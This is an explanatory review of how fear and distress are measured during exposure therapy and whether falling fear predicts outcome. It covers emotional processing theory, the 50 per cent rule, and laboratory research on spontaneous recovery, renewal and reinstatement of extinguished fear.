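# Distress and Fear Reduction During Exposure Therapy Sessions as Predictors of Outcome

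## What exposure therapy is and how distress is measured during it

Exposure therapy is a psychological treatment in which people repeatedly and deliberately face a situation, object, bodily sensation, thought or memory that they fear but that is safe enough to face. It is the oldest part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of treatments that work on behaviour and thinking. Therapists use it for phobias, panic disorder, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Fear usually rises when an exercise begins and often falls before it ends, and for decades therapists took that fall as the sign that treatment was working. To test this belief, researchers have to measure fear during a session and compare the measurements with how patients fare afterwards.

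Ruth, an invented patient, has panic disorder with agoraphobia. Panic disorder causes sudden attacks of intense fear, with a pounding heart, dizziness or breathlessness. Agoraphobia is fear of places that would be hard to leave during an attack. Two years ago Ruth had an attack in a supermarket queue and thought she was about to faint. Since then she has either had her groceries delivered or shopped with her husband, carrying a tranquilliser.

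Ruth and her therapist plan a visit to the shop. She will walk to the far end, fill a basket and join the longest queue, without her husband or the tablet. Before going in, she estimates how frightened she will get. Inside, her heart pounds but she stays, and every few minutes the therapist asks her to rate her fear as a number. Afterwards they talk over what happened, and she goes in again. During the week she repeats the trip alone as homework.

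Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, analysed visits of this kind by 268 patients from eight German centres. Treatment consisted of 12 sessions, two a week. Early sessions covered the nature of anxiety and exercises that provoke bodily sensations. Patients then faced a bus, a supermarket and a forest, followed by two situations of their own. Before the first supermarket visit, patients expected their fear to peak at 6.6 out of 10 on average, and it peaked at 5.3. For the second visit, the averages were 5.4 and 4.1, but the two visits do not cover exactly the same patients, since 230 recorded the first and only 167 the second.

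### Forms of exposure

Ruth's trip is in vivo exposure, which means contact with the real thing. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, describe three other forms:

- **Imaginal exposure.** The patient pictures the feared situation or memory vividly. It suits fears that no outing can reproduce, such as a past assault. Kellner, Santai Mareljic and Yassouridis (2026), in *Is Morning Exposure Therapy More Successful?*, used it with OCD patients who feared their own aggressive thoughts and who kept those thoughts in mind for 90 minutes.
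- **Interoceptive exposure.** The patient brings on a feared bodily sensation. *Brief treatments for panic disorder* gives hyperventilating and running up stairs as examples.
- **Virtual reality exposure.** A headset or simulator supplies the situation. In *Treating patients with driving phobia by virtual reality exposure therapy*, patients made about three simulated drives per session, each lasting some 20 minutes on average.

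Most therapists begin by working with the patient to list feared situations in order of difficulty, called a fear hierarchy, and work up from the mild or moderate ones. Starting with the most difficult situations is called flooding. In OCD, therapists add response prevention, where the patient might touch a door handle and then not wash their hands.

The Society of Clinical Psychology, a division of the American Psychological Association, lists exposure for specific phobias, PTSD and OCD among the treatments with strong support, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*. Exposure is also a core part of CBT for panic disorder and social anxiety. It is well established that exposure works on average, but much less clear why it works or how a therapist could tell during a session that it is working.

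### Cue, feared outcome and avoidance

Psychologists describe Ruth's problem in terms from conditioning experiments. The cue, or conditional stimulus, is whatever triggers her fear, such as the shop, the queue or her own racing heart. The feared outcome, or unconditional stimulus, is the harm she expects, which is fainting. In the laboratory, the cue might be a light and the outcome an electric shock. After several pairings, the light alone makes the heart beat faster. If the experimenter then shows the light repeatedly without the shock, this reaction weakens, a decline called extinction. Exposure therapy applies the same procedure to fears from everyday life.

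Exposure therapy matches the laboratory only loosely. Ruth has never fainted in a shop, so her feared outcome exists only as a prediction. Therapists therefore try to define the feared outcome precisely. In the trial behind *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy*, they typically defined it for panic disorder as a physical event, such as a heart attack or fainting, and for social anxiety as a visible sign of rejection, such as a remark or a facial expression. Some fears can't be tested this way. Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, give the example of OCD patients who expect cancer in ten years or hell after death.

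Avoidance keeps the fear going. Each home delivery spares Ruth an unpleasant hour, but she misses a chance to find out that she does not faint. Safety behaviours, the things people do during an exposure to prevent the feared outcome or reduce fear, can have a similar effect. If Ruth has the tablet in her pocket, she can believe that it kept her from fainting.

### The distress scale

Ruth's therapist asks for a number on the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), which the behaviour therapists Joseph Wolpe and Arnold Lazarus introduced in 1966. According to *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale* (Mattera and Zaboski, 2025), the patient assigns 100 to the worst anxiety they have ever felt or can imagine and 0 to absolute calm, then rates their current anxiety. In 1981 Wolpe added labels, including moderate, definitely unpleasant anxiety for 20 to 40 and near-panic for 80 to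 100. Many researchers use a shorter scale from 0 to 10.

Clinicians often use these ratings to order the hierarchy and to find a middle step when one task is rated 20 and the next 80. They also use them to decide when to end an exercise. A common rule of thumb is to stop once the rating has halved.

A single distress rating can mislead because it doesn't show which feeling the patient is rating. Mattera and Zaboski give the example of a patient with OCD who touches a contaminated object and keeps reporting 80 while the therapist waits for the rating to halve. When questioned, the patient turns out to be frustrated at the slow progress and hopeless about treatment, but not especially afraid of contamination. Patients may also give quite different ratings when asked about "your distress now" and "your worst distress during that exercise". Mattera and Zaboski advise therapists to name the feeling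 they want rated, ask what the rating reflects and watch what the patient does.

Some researchers also use bodily measures such as heart rate and skin conductance, but these often disagree with one another and with what patients report.

### Three measures of fear across sessions

From a series of ratings, researchers calculate three quantities. The formulas below follow Craske, Kircanski and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy*:

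- **Initial fear activation** = peak fear − baseline fear, in the first exposure.
- **Within-session fear reduction** = peak fear − end fear, in one session.
- **Between-session fear reduction** = peak fear in an earlier session − peak fear in a later session.

Many papers call the two reductions within-session and between-session habituation. Falling fear became a mark of success through emotional processing theory, in which all three quantities are signs that treatment is working.

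Suppose that Ruth and another invented patient, Martin, each make the same supermarket visit three times and rate their fear from 0 to 100.

| Session | Ruth: baseline | Ruth: peak | Ruth: end | Martin: baseline | Martin: peak | Martin: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 85 | 80 | 30 | 85 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 65 | 60 | 30 | 85 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

Ruth and Martin start with the same initial fear activation, 85 − 30 = 55. Ruth's within-session reduction is only 5 points on each visit to the shop, but her peak fear drops from 85 to 40 over the three visits, a between-session reduction of 45. Martin's fear falls by 60, 65 and 60 points during his visits, but he comes back almost as frightened as before, so his between-session reduction is only 5.

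A therapist who uses the halving rule would count all three of Martin's sessions as successes and none of Ruth's. Ruth seems to have the better prospects, but we can't confirm this from the table because it doesn't show how either of them lives afterwards. Her record also doesn't justify keeping patients distressed, since another patient might report 85 throughout all three sessions and then give up treatment.

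Small choices in the formulas affect the result. Elsner and colleagues subtracted the lowest rating after the peak instead of the last one, and the two differed in the first exposure for 31 of their 110 patients. In a study of young people with OCD described in *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, Benito and colleagues found no significant link between peak-minus-end fear and outcome. When they counted only decreases in fear that happened while nobody was using a strategy to reduce it, larger decreases were associated with greater improvement.

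The rule for ending a session also affects how much patients' final fear ratings vary. In *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment*, Richter, Hamm and colleagues generally told patients to stay in the situation until their fear had dropped to 2 or less out of 10. Most patients who follow such a rule will end with low fear, which leaves researchers less variation in end fear to relate to recovery. Elsner and colleagues stopped the first two exposures after exactly 45 minutes, whatever the rating, which allowed end fear to differ between patients.

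Distress can be compared between sessions only if patients do the same task each time. In the driving study, average peak distress was as high in the third session as in the first, but by then patients were attempting harder drives from the upper part of the hierarchy. Reaching the same peak on a harder task may well be progress.

### During the session, at the end of treatment, and later

SUDS ratings measure only how distressed a patient feels during a session. To find out whether symptoms are lower when treatment ends, researchers need a questionnaire, a clinical interview or a test of what the patient can now do. They have to repeat those assessments weeks or months later to see whether any improvement lasts.

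Foa and Kozak (1986), in *Emotional Processing of Fear*, separated what happens during therapy from its outcome, in which they included work, sleep and social life as well as fear. Craske and colleagues add that if a researcher used the peak rating in the last session as the outcome, between-session reduction would predict it almost automatically, because that rating is also used to calculate the reduction. They recommend measuring outcome with a standard clinical scale, or with a behavioural test at a later time, in another place or with a different example of the feared object.

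Kellner and colleagues compared morning with late-afternoon exposure and found no significant difference in within-session or between-session distress reduction. They did not measure clinical outcomes, so the study does not show whether patients recover better at one time of day.

Results at the end of treatment can also differ from results at follow-up. Richter and colleagues randomly assigned 124 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia to ordinary exposure or to exposure with instructions to increase their fear, for instance by hyperventilating. When treatment ended, scores on a scale of panic and agoraphobia symptoms had fallen by 15.1 points with ordinary exposure and by 10.7 with the added instructions. Four months later, the total reductions were 15.9 and 14.3 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

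### What a weak predictor is

Researchers usually express the link between a process measure and an outcome as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, the two have no linear relationship, and at 1 or −1, a straight line predicts one perfectly from the other. The square of *r*, called the variance explained, is the proportion of the variation in patients' outcomes that is associated with variation in the process measure.

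Elsner and colleagues took distress ratings every three minutes during exposure and correlated the fall in distress with the improvement in OCD symptoms after 20 sessions. The correlation was .26 for the first exposure, so the fall in distress accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement. For the second exposure, an exact repeat of the first a few days later, the correlation was .01. For the reduction in distress between sessions it was .05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation.

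A correlation of .26 is of little use for judging an individual patient. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 patients with an above-average fall in distress will also show above-average improvement, compared with 50 by chance. Craske and colleagues cite a 1970 study that found a much higher correlation, .91, between outcome and between-session reduction in heart rate. That is 83% of the variance, but the result did not extend to skin conductance. Even a correlation that high would not prove that falling fear caused the recovery, because people with milder problems may both calm down and get better sooner.

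Small samples also add uncertainty. With 110 patients, a correlation of .26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .08 to .43, and many studies have had fewer patients. *Emotional Processing Theory Put to Test* (Rupp, Doebler and colleagues, 2016) pooled data from 490 patients for initial fear activation and 304 for between-session reduction. It had only five studies, with 116 patients, for within-session reduction, the measure that therapists had watched most closely.

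## Emotional processing theory and the case for waiting until fear falls

Therapists closely watched how far fear fell during a session because of emotional processing theory, which the psychologists Edna Foa and Michael Kozak published in 1986. Exposure was already an established treatment. Foa and Kozak cited long-term improvement in about three quarters of patients with agoraphobia or OCD, which clinicians had long considered intractable. They wanted to explain how facing a fear reduces it and why some patients do not benefit.

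### The fear network

They started from the psychologist Peter Lang's proposal that memory holds a fear as a network of linked information. Some elements of the network represent the feared situation, or stimulus, which for Ruth would include the supermarket and the queue. Others represent the person's responses, including what they say, what they do and how their body reacts. Ruth's would include her pounding heart and her urge to leave. The rest represent what the situation and the responses mean, and one of Ruth's would be the idea that a pounding heart leads to fainting.

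Foa and Kozak described the network as a program for escaping danger and argued that the meaning it contains makes it a fear network. Someone running ahead of a rival who carries a baton sees and does much the same things as someone running ahead of an attacker who carries a club, but only the second runner is escaping a threat. Anything that matches part of the network can activate all of it. In an intense phobia, even a slight match can be enough, so a coiled garden hose can terrify someone who is afraid of snakes.

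In anxiety disorders, the meaning elements contain errors. Some patients overestimate how likely harm is. Others are right about the likelihood but exaggerate how bad the event would be, such as an academic who dreads the questions he will certainly get about his theory.

To correct these errors, treatment must activate the network, because a memory can't be changed unless it is activated. It must also supply information that is incompatible with what the network contains. Foa and Kozak called the resulting change emotional processing. This change can weaken or strengthen fear. If a dog mauled a patient with a dog phobia during a session, for example, the new information would strengthen the fear.

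Neither condition requires fear to fall before the session ends. Ruth could activate her network by joining the queue, and learn that she does not faint, while staying frightened throughout. The emphasis on falling fear came from a further argument about what counts as incompatible information.

### Why falling fear counted as corrective information

Nobody can observe a memory network directly, so Foa and Kozak inferred its state from the fear patients showed during treatment. They proposed that initial fear activation indicates that the network is active, and that fear reduction within and between sessions indicates that it is changing.

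Within-session reduction was also supposed to help cause the change. If Ruth's heart slows while she is still in the queue, this is evidence that a queue and a pounding heart do not always go together, which weakens the link between stimulus and response. The slowing also contradicts two common beliefs about fear. Many patients think that anxiety will continue until they escape, and some, especially those with agoraphobia, think it will build until they go mad or their heart stops. If Ruth left when her fear peaked, she would feel better outside and could conclude that leaving had saved her.

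Falling fear can also change how bad an event seems. The academic can learn that his discomfort passes quickly, even though he can't learn that questions are unlikely. Finally, Foa and Kozak suggested that high arousal interferes with learning, so a calmer patient can better take in the evidence that nothing external has harmed them.

Beliefs about outside harm change more slowly. Someone who fears a latent infection needs time and repeated exposures to learn that no illness follows. As those beliefs weaken, peak fear falls from one session to the next. Foa and Kozak therefore expected within-session fear reduction to come before between-session reduction and make it possible.

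### The 50 per cent rule

If fear has to fall during the session, the session must be long enough for that to happen. Foa and Kozak collected studies of how long this took. People with a specific phobia who faced the real object began to calm down after about 20 minutes, as measured by heart rate. Volunteers who feared public speaking took about 25 minutes when they imagined it, and patients with agoraphobia took about 50 minutes with imagined scenes and an hour in real situations. A therapist who always stopped after half an hour would therefore send many patients home while their fear was still near its peak. Ending the session when the patient's fear rating has fallen, rather than after a fixed time, allows for these differences.

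The 1986 article gives no figure for how far fear should fall. Halving is a clinical convention, still used in treatments such as prolonged exposure, Foa's treatment for PTSD. In prolonged exposure, patients recount the trauma memory aloud and approach situations they have been avoiding. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* (2022), a set of training handouts, includes the instruction to stay in an avoided situation for 35 to 45 minutes or until distress has halved. In *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, a trial with US veterans, patients stayed in such situations until their distress had dropped by half. GoodTherapy's *Exposure Tracking Log* (2024), a worksheet for patients, has a reminder to continue until the peak rating has fallen "by at least half".

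The theory gives no reason to prefer 50% to any other figure. A patient whose fear rating drops 40 points, from 100 to 60, fails the 50% criterion, while one whose rating drops 20 points, from 40 to 20, meets it. If the point is to learn that fear does not last forever, a smaller drop might be enough. In its handouts, the Center for Deployment Psychology suggests that therapists point to a fall from 100 to 85 as the beginning of habituation.

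### The evidence in favour of waiting

In early studies, the three indicators tended to accompany improvement. Foa and Kozak cite two studies, from 1970 and 1979, of people who imagined what they feared in gradual steps. Those who benefited most had faster heart rates during the first images, and their heart rates fell more as the images continued.

A 1983 study by Foa and colleagues of 50 OCD patients provided the best support for the full sequence. Foa and McLean (2016), in *The Efficacy of Exposure Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders and Its Underlying Mechanisms*, report that patients whose fear fell more, both within and between sessions, had better outcomes. A statistical analysis linked within-session reduction to between-session reduction, and between-session reduction to outcome, in the order the theory predicted. But patients who were more afraid in the first exposures improved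 less, the opposite of what the activation indicator would suggest.

Researchers also compared continuous sessions with interrupted ones. In one experiment, volunteers who feared public speaking imagined feared scenes for either 50 unbroken minutes or two 25-minute periods with a ten-minute break between them. Fear rose and then fell only in the unbroken sessions, which also produced a larger reduction in fear across sessions. In another experiment, OCD patients did better after 80 continuous minutes of exposure than after eight ten-minute periods.

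Total exposure time was the same in both arms of these experiments, so the advantage did not come from extra practice. The fall in fear may not explain it either. Baker, Mystkowski and colleagues (2010), in *Does Habituation Matter?*, suggest that long exposures could work by lasting past the point when a person expects harm. If Ruth is sure that she will faint within half an hour, she learns after thirty minutes that she was wrong, even if she is still frightened.

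A small set of data from Foa and Kozak's clinic bears on the belief that fear is dangerous. OCD patients completed a questionnaire about threat before and after treatment. Those whose fear of their own anxiety fell more also showed more improvement in compulsive behaviour (r = .85). Changes in how much they feared outside harm did not correlate significantly with improvement. Foa and Kozak called these data preliminary, and because both changes were measured over the same period, the correlation doesn't establish which came first. Still, the result fits the idea that some patients need to learn that they can survive being afraid.

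For OCD there is also a practical reason to wait. A patient who goes home with distress at 80 may find it hard not to wash, and washing would let them credit the ritual with preventing harm. At 40 the urge should be easier to resist. Foa and McLean add that patients who record their distress during exercises at home can see it decline without a ritual. A therapist could accept this argument without accepting the theory, since lower distress might make a ritual less tempting even if it taught the patient nothing. The argument is weaker for patients without rituals.

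### When fear fell and nothing lasting changed

Foa and Kozak already knew that a fall in fear could be misleading. In a 1982 experiment, 16 OCD patients held an object they considered contaminated. On one day they talked with the therapist about their thoughts and feelings, and on the other they played a video game. Fear fell during both sessions, but the next day it remained lower in patients who had begun with the conversation and returned in those who had begun with the game.

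One patient who felt contaminated by urine became very anxious each day when the therapist put some on his arm, then calmed down within three to five minutes. He was imagining that he had frozen the spots so that they could not spread, and then he stopped paying attention to them. His anxiety rating fell because he was mentally avoiding the exposure. After the therapist stopped this, his fear declined gradually, as it did in most patients.

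Foa had also described OCD patients who were convinced that their fears were realistic. Their fear fell during each session but had returned by the next. Foa and Kozak proposed that the patients in all these examples had failed to take in the corrective information. On that reading, within-session reduction was still necessary but not sufficient.

Later findings made it hard to defend even as a necessary step. In a 1988 study of 14 OCD patients by Kozak, Foa and a colleague, fear fell significantly within sessions, but the size of the fall was not correlated with outcome. Baker and colleagues treated 44 students with a fear of heights and found almost no correlation between the two reductions (−.04 for distress ratings and .03 for heart rate). With so few students, the study could have missed a modest link, but a prerequisite should have produced a stronger correlation.

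### How the theory changed

Foa revised the theory in stages with different colleagues. In the original version, new information altered the pathological fear network. Animal research on learning suggested that extinction creates new associations and leaves the old ones in place, so in 1996 Foa and Richard McNally proposed that exposure instead builds a second, realistic network that competes with the first. The two networks share many elements, and the same supermarket could activate either. In their account, treatment succeeds when the new network is easier to retrieve, and relapse means that the old one has become active again.

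Later accounts of the theory gave within-session reduction a smaller role. In 1999 Foa and Lisa Jaycox explained its value by saying that it contradicts one belief, that anxiety will go on indefinitely and end in something like a loss of control. According to Foa and McLean, *Emotional Processing Theory* (2006), by Foa, Huppert and Cahill, no longer treated it as critical for improvement. The training handouts, veterans' trial and worksheet that contain the halving rule all appeared after this change.

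Foa (2011), in *Prolonged Exposure Therapy*, suggests that a patient with a dog phobia might learn that "The small dog did not bite me" or that "my anxiety did not last forever". Only the second lesson depends on fear falling. By 2016, Foa and McLean emphasized emotional engagement, disconfirmed beliefs and the reduction of fear between sessions. They also noted that two small studies had found no loss of benefit when therapists shortened the time patients spent recounting a trauma.

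The best evidence for the new emphasis on beliefs comes from studies of PTSD. Foa and McLean describe studies of women who had survived assault, people with both PTSD and alcohol dependence, and adolescents who had been sexually abused. During prolonged exposure, negative beliefs such as "I am completely incompetent" weakened before symptoms improved, rather than after. This order makes it more plausible that belief change helps cause recovery, although a third factor could cause both. Adolescents who received a comparison treatment, client-centred therapy, showed a similar pattern, so the mechanism may not be specific to exposure.

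The evidence from OCD is weaker. One study found that changes in obsessive beliefs, such as perfectionism and an inflated sense of responsibility, did not account for later improvement. Foa and McLean reply that their theory is about different beliefs, which concern how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and whether distress will ever end. The reply is reasonable, but it means the claim about OCD has not been tested directly, as they acknowledge.

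### What the revised theory predicts

The original theory does not easily explain Ruth's ratings, because her fear dropped between visits to the shop but barely fell during them. The revised theory easily explains this pattern, provided that she was learning that she does not faint. It predicts a worse outcome for Martin, whose ratings showed the reverse.

In the revised theory, Foa and McLean also suggest that waiting may still be worthwhile for patients who strongly believe that distress will be unbearable or endless, because feeling it fall would disprove the belief. They had no test of this idea. If it is right, therapists should decide whether to wait by asking what each patient expects, rather than by following one rule for everyone.

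Fear must still be activated, but more fear is not necessarily better. Foa and Kozak thought that very high arousal could block learning, and Richter and colleagues note that later versions of the theory allow that excessive activation may stop patients from attending to new information. The Center for Deployment Psychology's handouts cover patients who become so overwhelmed by a trauma memory that they dissociate or have flashbacks. Therapists can lower the intensity by asking these patients to open their eyes and tell the story in the past tense. Rupp and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that initial activation was the only indicator without a confirmed link to outcome.

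The theory now has several points in common with its main rival, the inhibitory learning model. In both, exposure creates a new memory that competes with the old one, and people learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened. Evidence that corrected beliefs lead to recovery therefore doesn't favor either one. They still differ on fear reduction between sessions, which Foa and McLean regard as important for success and proponents of the inhibitory model consider an unreliable guide to learning.

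Critics do not always distinguish the 1986 and 1996 versions of the theory. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, a meeting report, treats the return of extinguished fear as evidence against emotional processing theory. This is a serious problem for the 1986 version, in which treatment corrects the fear memory itself, but the 1996 version includes an explanation of relapse. Foa's later summaries are not entirely clear on this point. In the 2011 article, new information either enters the old network or forms a competing one, and these alternatives have different implications for whether fear can return after successful treatment.

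## Laboratory experiments on why extinguished fear comes back

Foa's 2011 summary left open whether exposure changes a fear memory or adds a competing one. Watching patients calm down during a session can't settle this, because both processes would look the same. Animal researchers found a way to tell them apart. They extinguish a fear until the animal stops showing it, change one thing, such as the place, and present the cue again. The animal typically becomes frightened again, whereas it should stay calm if it had lost the original learning.

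### The standard experiment

Researchers add a later test to the usual conditioning procedure of acquisition and extinction. During acquisition, a rat learns to freeze at a tone that signals a foot shock. During extinction, the experimenter plays the tone without the shock, and the freezing fades. In the test, often a day or more later, the experimenter again plays the tone without the shock and records how much of the time the rat is frozen.

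Experiments with people follow the same plan. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 242 studies. The cue is often a picture of a coloured lamp or a simple shape. The unpleasant event is usually a shock, though some researchers use a scream or a film clip. Participants also see a second picture that the shock never follows. Someone who is just tense will react to both pictures, so researchers look at the difference between the reactions. They measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating, the strength of the startle reflex, and how strongly participants expect the shock.

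### Spontaneous recovery

Sometimes fear returns just because time has passed. Ivan Pavlov described this effect, spontaneous recovery, in 1927. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reports that in his laboratory the response on the first test trial could be as strong as it had been at the end of conditioning, but it had usually weakened by the second trial.

Cody Brooks and Bouton tested whether the animals had forgotten what they learned during extinction or had failed to recall it. They presented a brief extra signal at various points during extinction. When they presented the same signal again just before the delayed test, less of the old response came back. A reminder could not have helped if the animals had lost the extinction learning, so they must still have had it.

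Most human studies test for the return of fear about 24 hours after extinction, but patients usually face much longer gaps. If Ruth went back to having her groceries delivered for three months after treatment, she might be frightened on her next trip to the supermarket even though nothing bad had happened there.

### Renewal

Fear can also return when the surroundings change, an effect called renewal. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues taught 32 rats to fear a tone in one chamber, then extinguished the fear in another that looked, felt and smelled different. Half the rats began extinction the next day and half waited 27 days, a delay chosen because people with PTSD often live with their symptoms for years before seeking treatment.

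After four extinction sessions, every rat heard the tone in both chambers. On the first trial, all 16 rats in the one-day group and 14 of the 16 in the 27-day group froze more in the chamber where they had been shocked than in the extinction chamber. In a second experiment, the researchers tested another 32 rats in a third chamber, where no rat had been shocked. On the first trial, 29 of them froze more there than in the extinction chamber, so leaving the place where extinction happened was enough to bring fear back.

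The rats stayed fairly calm in the extinction chamber, so the fall in fear reflected learning, but learning tied to that chamber. The renewed fear also faded quickly, and freezing no longer differed significantly between the chambers by the fourth trial of the first experiment and the third trial of the second.

Longer extinction does not reliably prevent renewal. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats had eight pairings of a cue with shock and then 84 extinction trials. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of those trials, but the fear returned when they went back to the chamber where they had been shocked. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and one study found as much renewal after 100 trials as after 20. In the experiment Bouton describes, the rats' behavior during the last 60 or so trials gave no sign that they could still show fear elsewhere.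 Similarly, a therapist who relies on the final distress rating of a session cannot tell from it whether the patient's fear could return in another setting.

Renewal also occurs in people. In *Return of fear in a human differential conditioning paradigm* (2005), participants learned to associate a slide with a loud noise in either a dark or a lit room, then underwent extinction under the opposite lighting. When the original lighting was restored, their skin response returned and their ratings of how much they had expected the noise rose again.

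*Renewal of conditioned fear responses using a film clip* tested 50 healthy volunteers over two days, with a desk or a bookcase as the setting. Responses returned on all measures in volunteers whose setting changed for extinction and then changed back, but not in those who stayed in one setting throughout. However, startle and sweating increased for the safe picture as well as the threatening one, and only the expectancy ratings showed a return of fear specific to the threatening picture. The bodily responses may therefore partly reflect general alertness after the change of setting.

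### Reinstatement and rapid reacquisition

In reinstatement, extinguished fear of a cue comes back after the unpleasant event happens again without the cue. In a typical experiment, a rat whose fear of a tone has been extinguished receives a few shocks without the tone. When it hears the tone again, often the next day, it is afraid.

In experiments that Bouton ran with Robert Bolles and others, those extra shocks revived fear of the tone only if the rats received them in the chamber where they were later tested. The rats had learned to expect shocks there, and this expectation revived their fear of the tone. The expectation was far less likely to increase fear of a tone that had never gone through extinction, which suggests that extinguished cues are especially sensitive to what else an animal knows about its surroundings. Later work by another group suggests that shocks in the extinction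 chamber can also revive fear of the tone when it is played elsewhere.

Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing Exposure Therapy*, give a clinical parallel. Someone who has overcome a fear of asking questions in work meetings may become afraid again after being rejected in another social situation, or possibly even after a car accident. Human experiments have had mixed results. Haaker, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal Assessment of Long-Term Memory Recall and Reinstatement*, note that some earlier studies found a return of fear specific to the threatening cue, while others found a general increase. *A review on human reinstatement studies* (2014) described the field as "still in its infancy".

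If the cue and the unpleasant event occur together again, the response may return faster than an animal would learn it from scratch, which is called rapid reacquisition. But relearning can be slower than the original learning after many extinction trials.

### A cue with two meanings

Bouton explains these results by proposing that extinction gives the cue a second meaning without erasing the first. He compares the cue to the word "Fire!", which has one effect in a cinema and another at a shooting range. After extinction, a tone can mean either that a shock is coming or that no shock is coming, and the context determines which meaning the animal retrieves.

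Bouton's definition of context includes the physical setting, the passage of time, and internal states such as the effects of a drug. On this view, spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal in which the time has changed rather than the place. A reminder of extinction reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal, which supports this view.

Extinction learning depends more on context than the original learning does. In an experiment by Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham, rats learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. Some then had extinction in a different chamber, where the lever no longer delivered the drugs. They pressed it there as often as rats that had stayed in the original chamber, so the original learning had transferred fully. When they returned to the original chamber, they pressed about as often as they had when extinction began, so the extinction learning had not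 transferred back. If exposure works similarly, Ruth's fear could spread from one shop to every other shop, while her new sense of safety stays limited to the shop where she practised.

Fear might also return if extinction erased only part of the original learning. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show how this could happen. In the simplest version of their model, everything present on a trial has a weight, positive if it predicts harm and negative if it predicts safety:

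- **Predicted fear** = the sum of the weights of everything present, or zero if the sum is negative.
- **New weight** = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − predicted fear), where the outcome is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a tone starts extinction with a weight of 1, the extinction chamber starts with a weight of 0, and the learning rate is 0.3. On the first trial the model predicts fear of 1 and no shock comes, so both weights fall by 0.3. The last column below shows the fear the tone would cause in a neutral place at the same moment.

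| Before trial | Tone weight | Chamber weight | Fear in the chamber | Fear elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Many trials later | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

By the end of extinction, fear in the chamber has gone, but the tone keeps half its original weight. The chamber has gained a negative weight that cancels what remains of the tone's and protects it from unlearning. Further trials change neither weight, because the rat already expects no shock and is not surprised when none comes. This would explain why 100 extinction trials can leave as much renewal as 20. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative weights decay with time.

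In the simple version, the extinction chamber becomes a general safety signal, so it should also reduce fear of other cues. Charles and colleagues tested this by pairing a clicking sound with shock in a third chamber and then playing it in the other two. The rats froze equally in both, so the extinction chamber's effect seems to have been specific to the tone, as Bouton's account predicts. Paskewitz and colleagues discuss a similar problem and simulate another version, with separate weights for combinations of a cue and a place.

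The two accounts differ on how much of the original learning survives extinction, and so on what therapists should aim for. Paskewitz and colleagues want patients to unlearn as much of the fear as possible during exposure, while Bouton's account supports making the new learning easier to retrieve. In both accounts, fear can reach zero by the end of extinction and return later.

Craske and colleagues add that how much fear had fallen by the end of extinction did not predict fear at a later test in animals or human volunteers. They also cite an animal study in which sustained arousal during extinction was associated with less fear afterwards. This is weak support for keeping patients distressed, since the rats in the renewal experiments grew calmer as they learned.

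### How often fear returns after treatment

*Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* (Fagioli, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 19% and 62% of successfully treated patients have some return of fear. The range is too wide to predict how an individual patient will do. "Some return" also includes much smaller changes than full relapse. A patient may be more nervous than on the last day of treatment but still far better than before it.

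Researchers have had little success predicting whose fear will return. Fagioli and colleagues report that neither high fear before treatment nor the reduction in fear during it is consistently linked to later return. They reanalysed data from 40 people with social anxiety disorder who gave four five-minute speeches in a single session and came back a month later. In the original analysis, neither changes in self-reported fear nor changes in bodily response across treatment predicted whose fear returned.

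A reaction-time test predicted return of fear better. Participants sorted pictures with two keys, and the test measured whether they were quicker when public speaking shared a key with "I like" or with "I don't like". Those whose automatic reaction to public speaking was less negative after treatment had less return of fear. One interpretation is that the others had learned to control their fear with effort, without changing what public speaking meant to them. The reanalysis also linked a less negative reaction to greater variability in resting heart rate, but that result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = .047). With 40 participants, both findings need replication.

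### Fear ratings minute by minute

Portêlo, Shiban and Maia (2021), in *Mathematical Characterization of Changes in Fear During Exposure Therapy*, examined how fear falls and returns using data from 30 women with spider phobia, who rated their fear every minute during virtual reality exposures. Half the women encountered the spider in one virtual setting and half in several.

In both groups, an exponential curve best described how fear fell within an exposure, meaning that it dropped by a constant proportion each minute. If the drop were 10% a minute, a rating of 80 would become 72 after one minute, about 47 after five and about 28 after ten. The rate of decay was the same from one exposure to the next. A two-parameter model closely matched individual women's ratings and accurately predicted their ratings in a further test exposure.

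If fear falls towards zero by a constant percentage each minute, it takes the same time to halve from any starting point. At 10% a minute, that is between six and seven minutes, whether the patient starts at 80 or at 20. A therapist who followed the halving rule would therefore end every exposure after about the same time, and that time would not show whether the patient was improving between sessions. Progress would appear in the starting level, which depends on how much fear returns between exposures.

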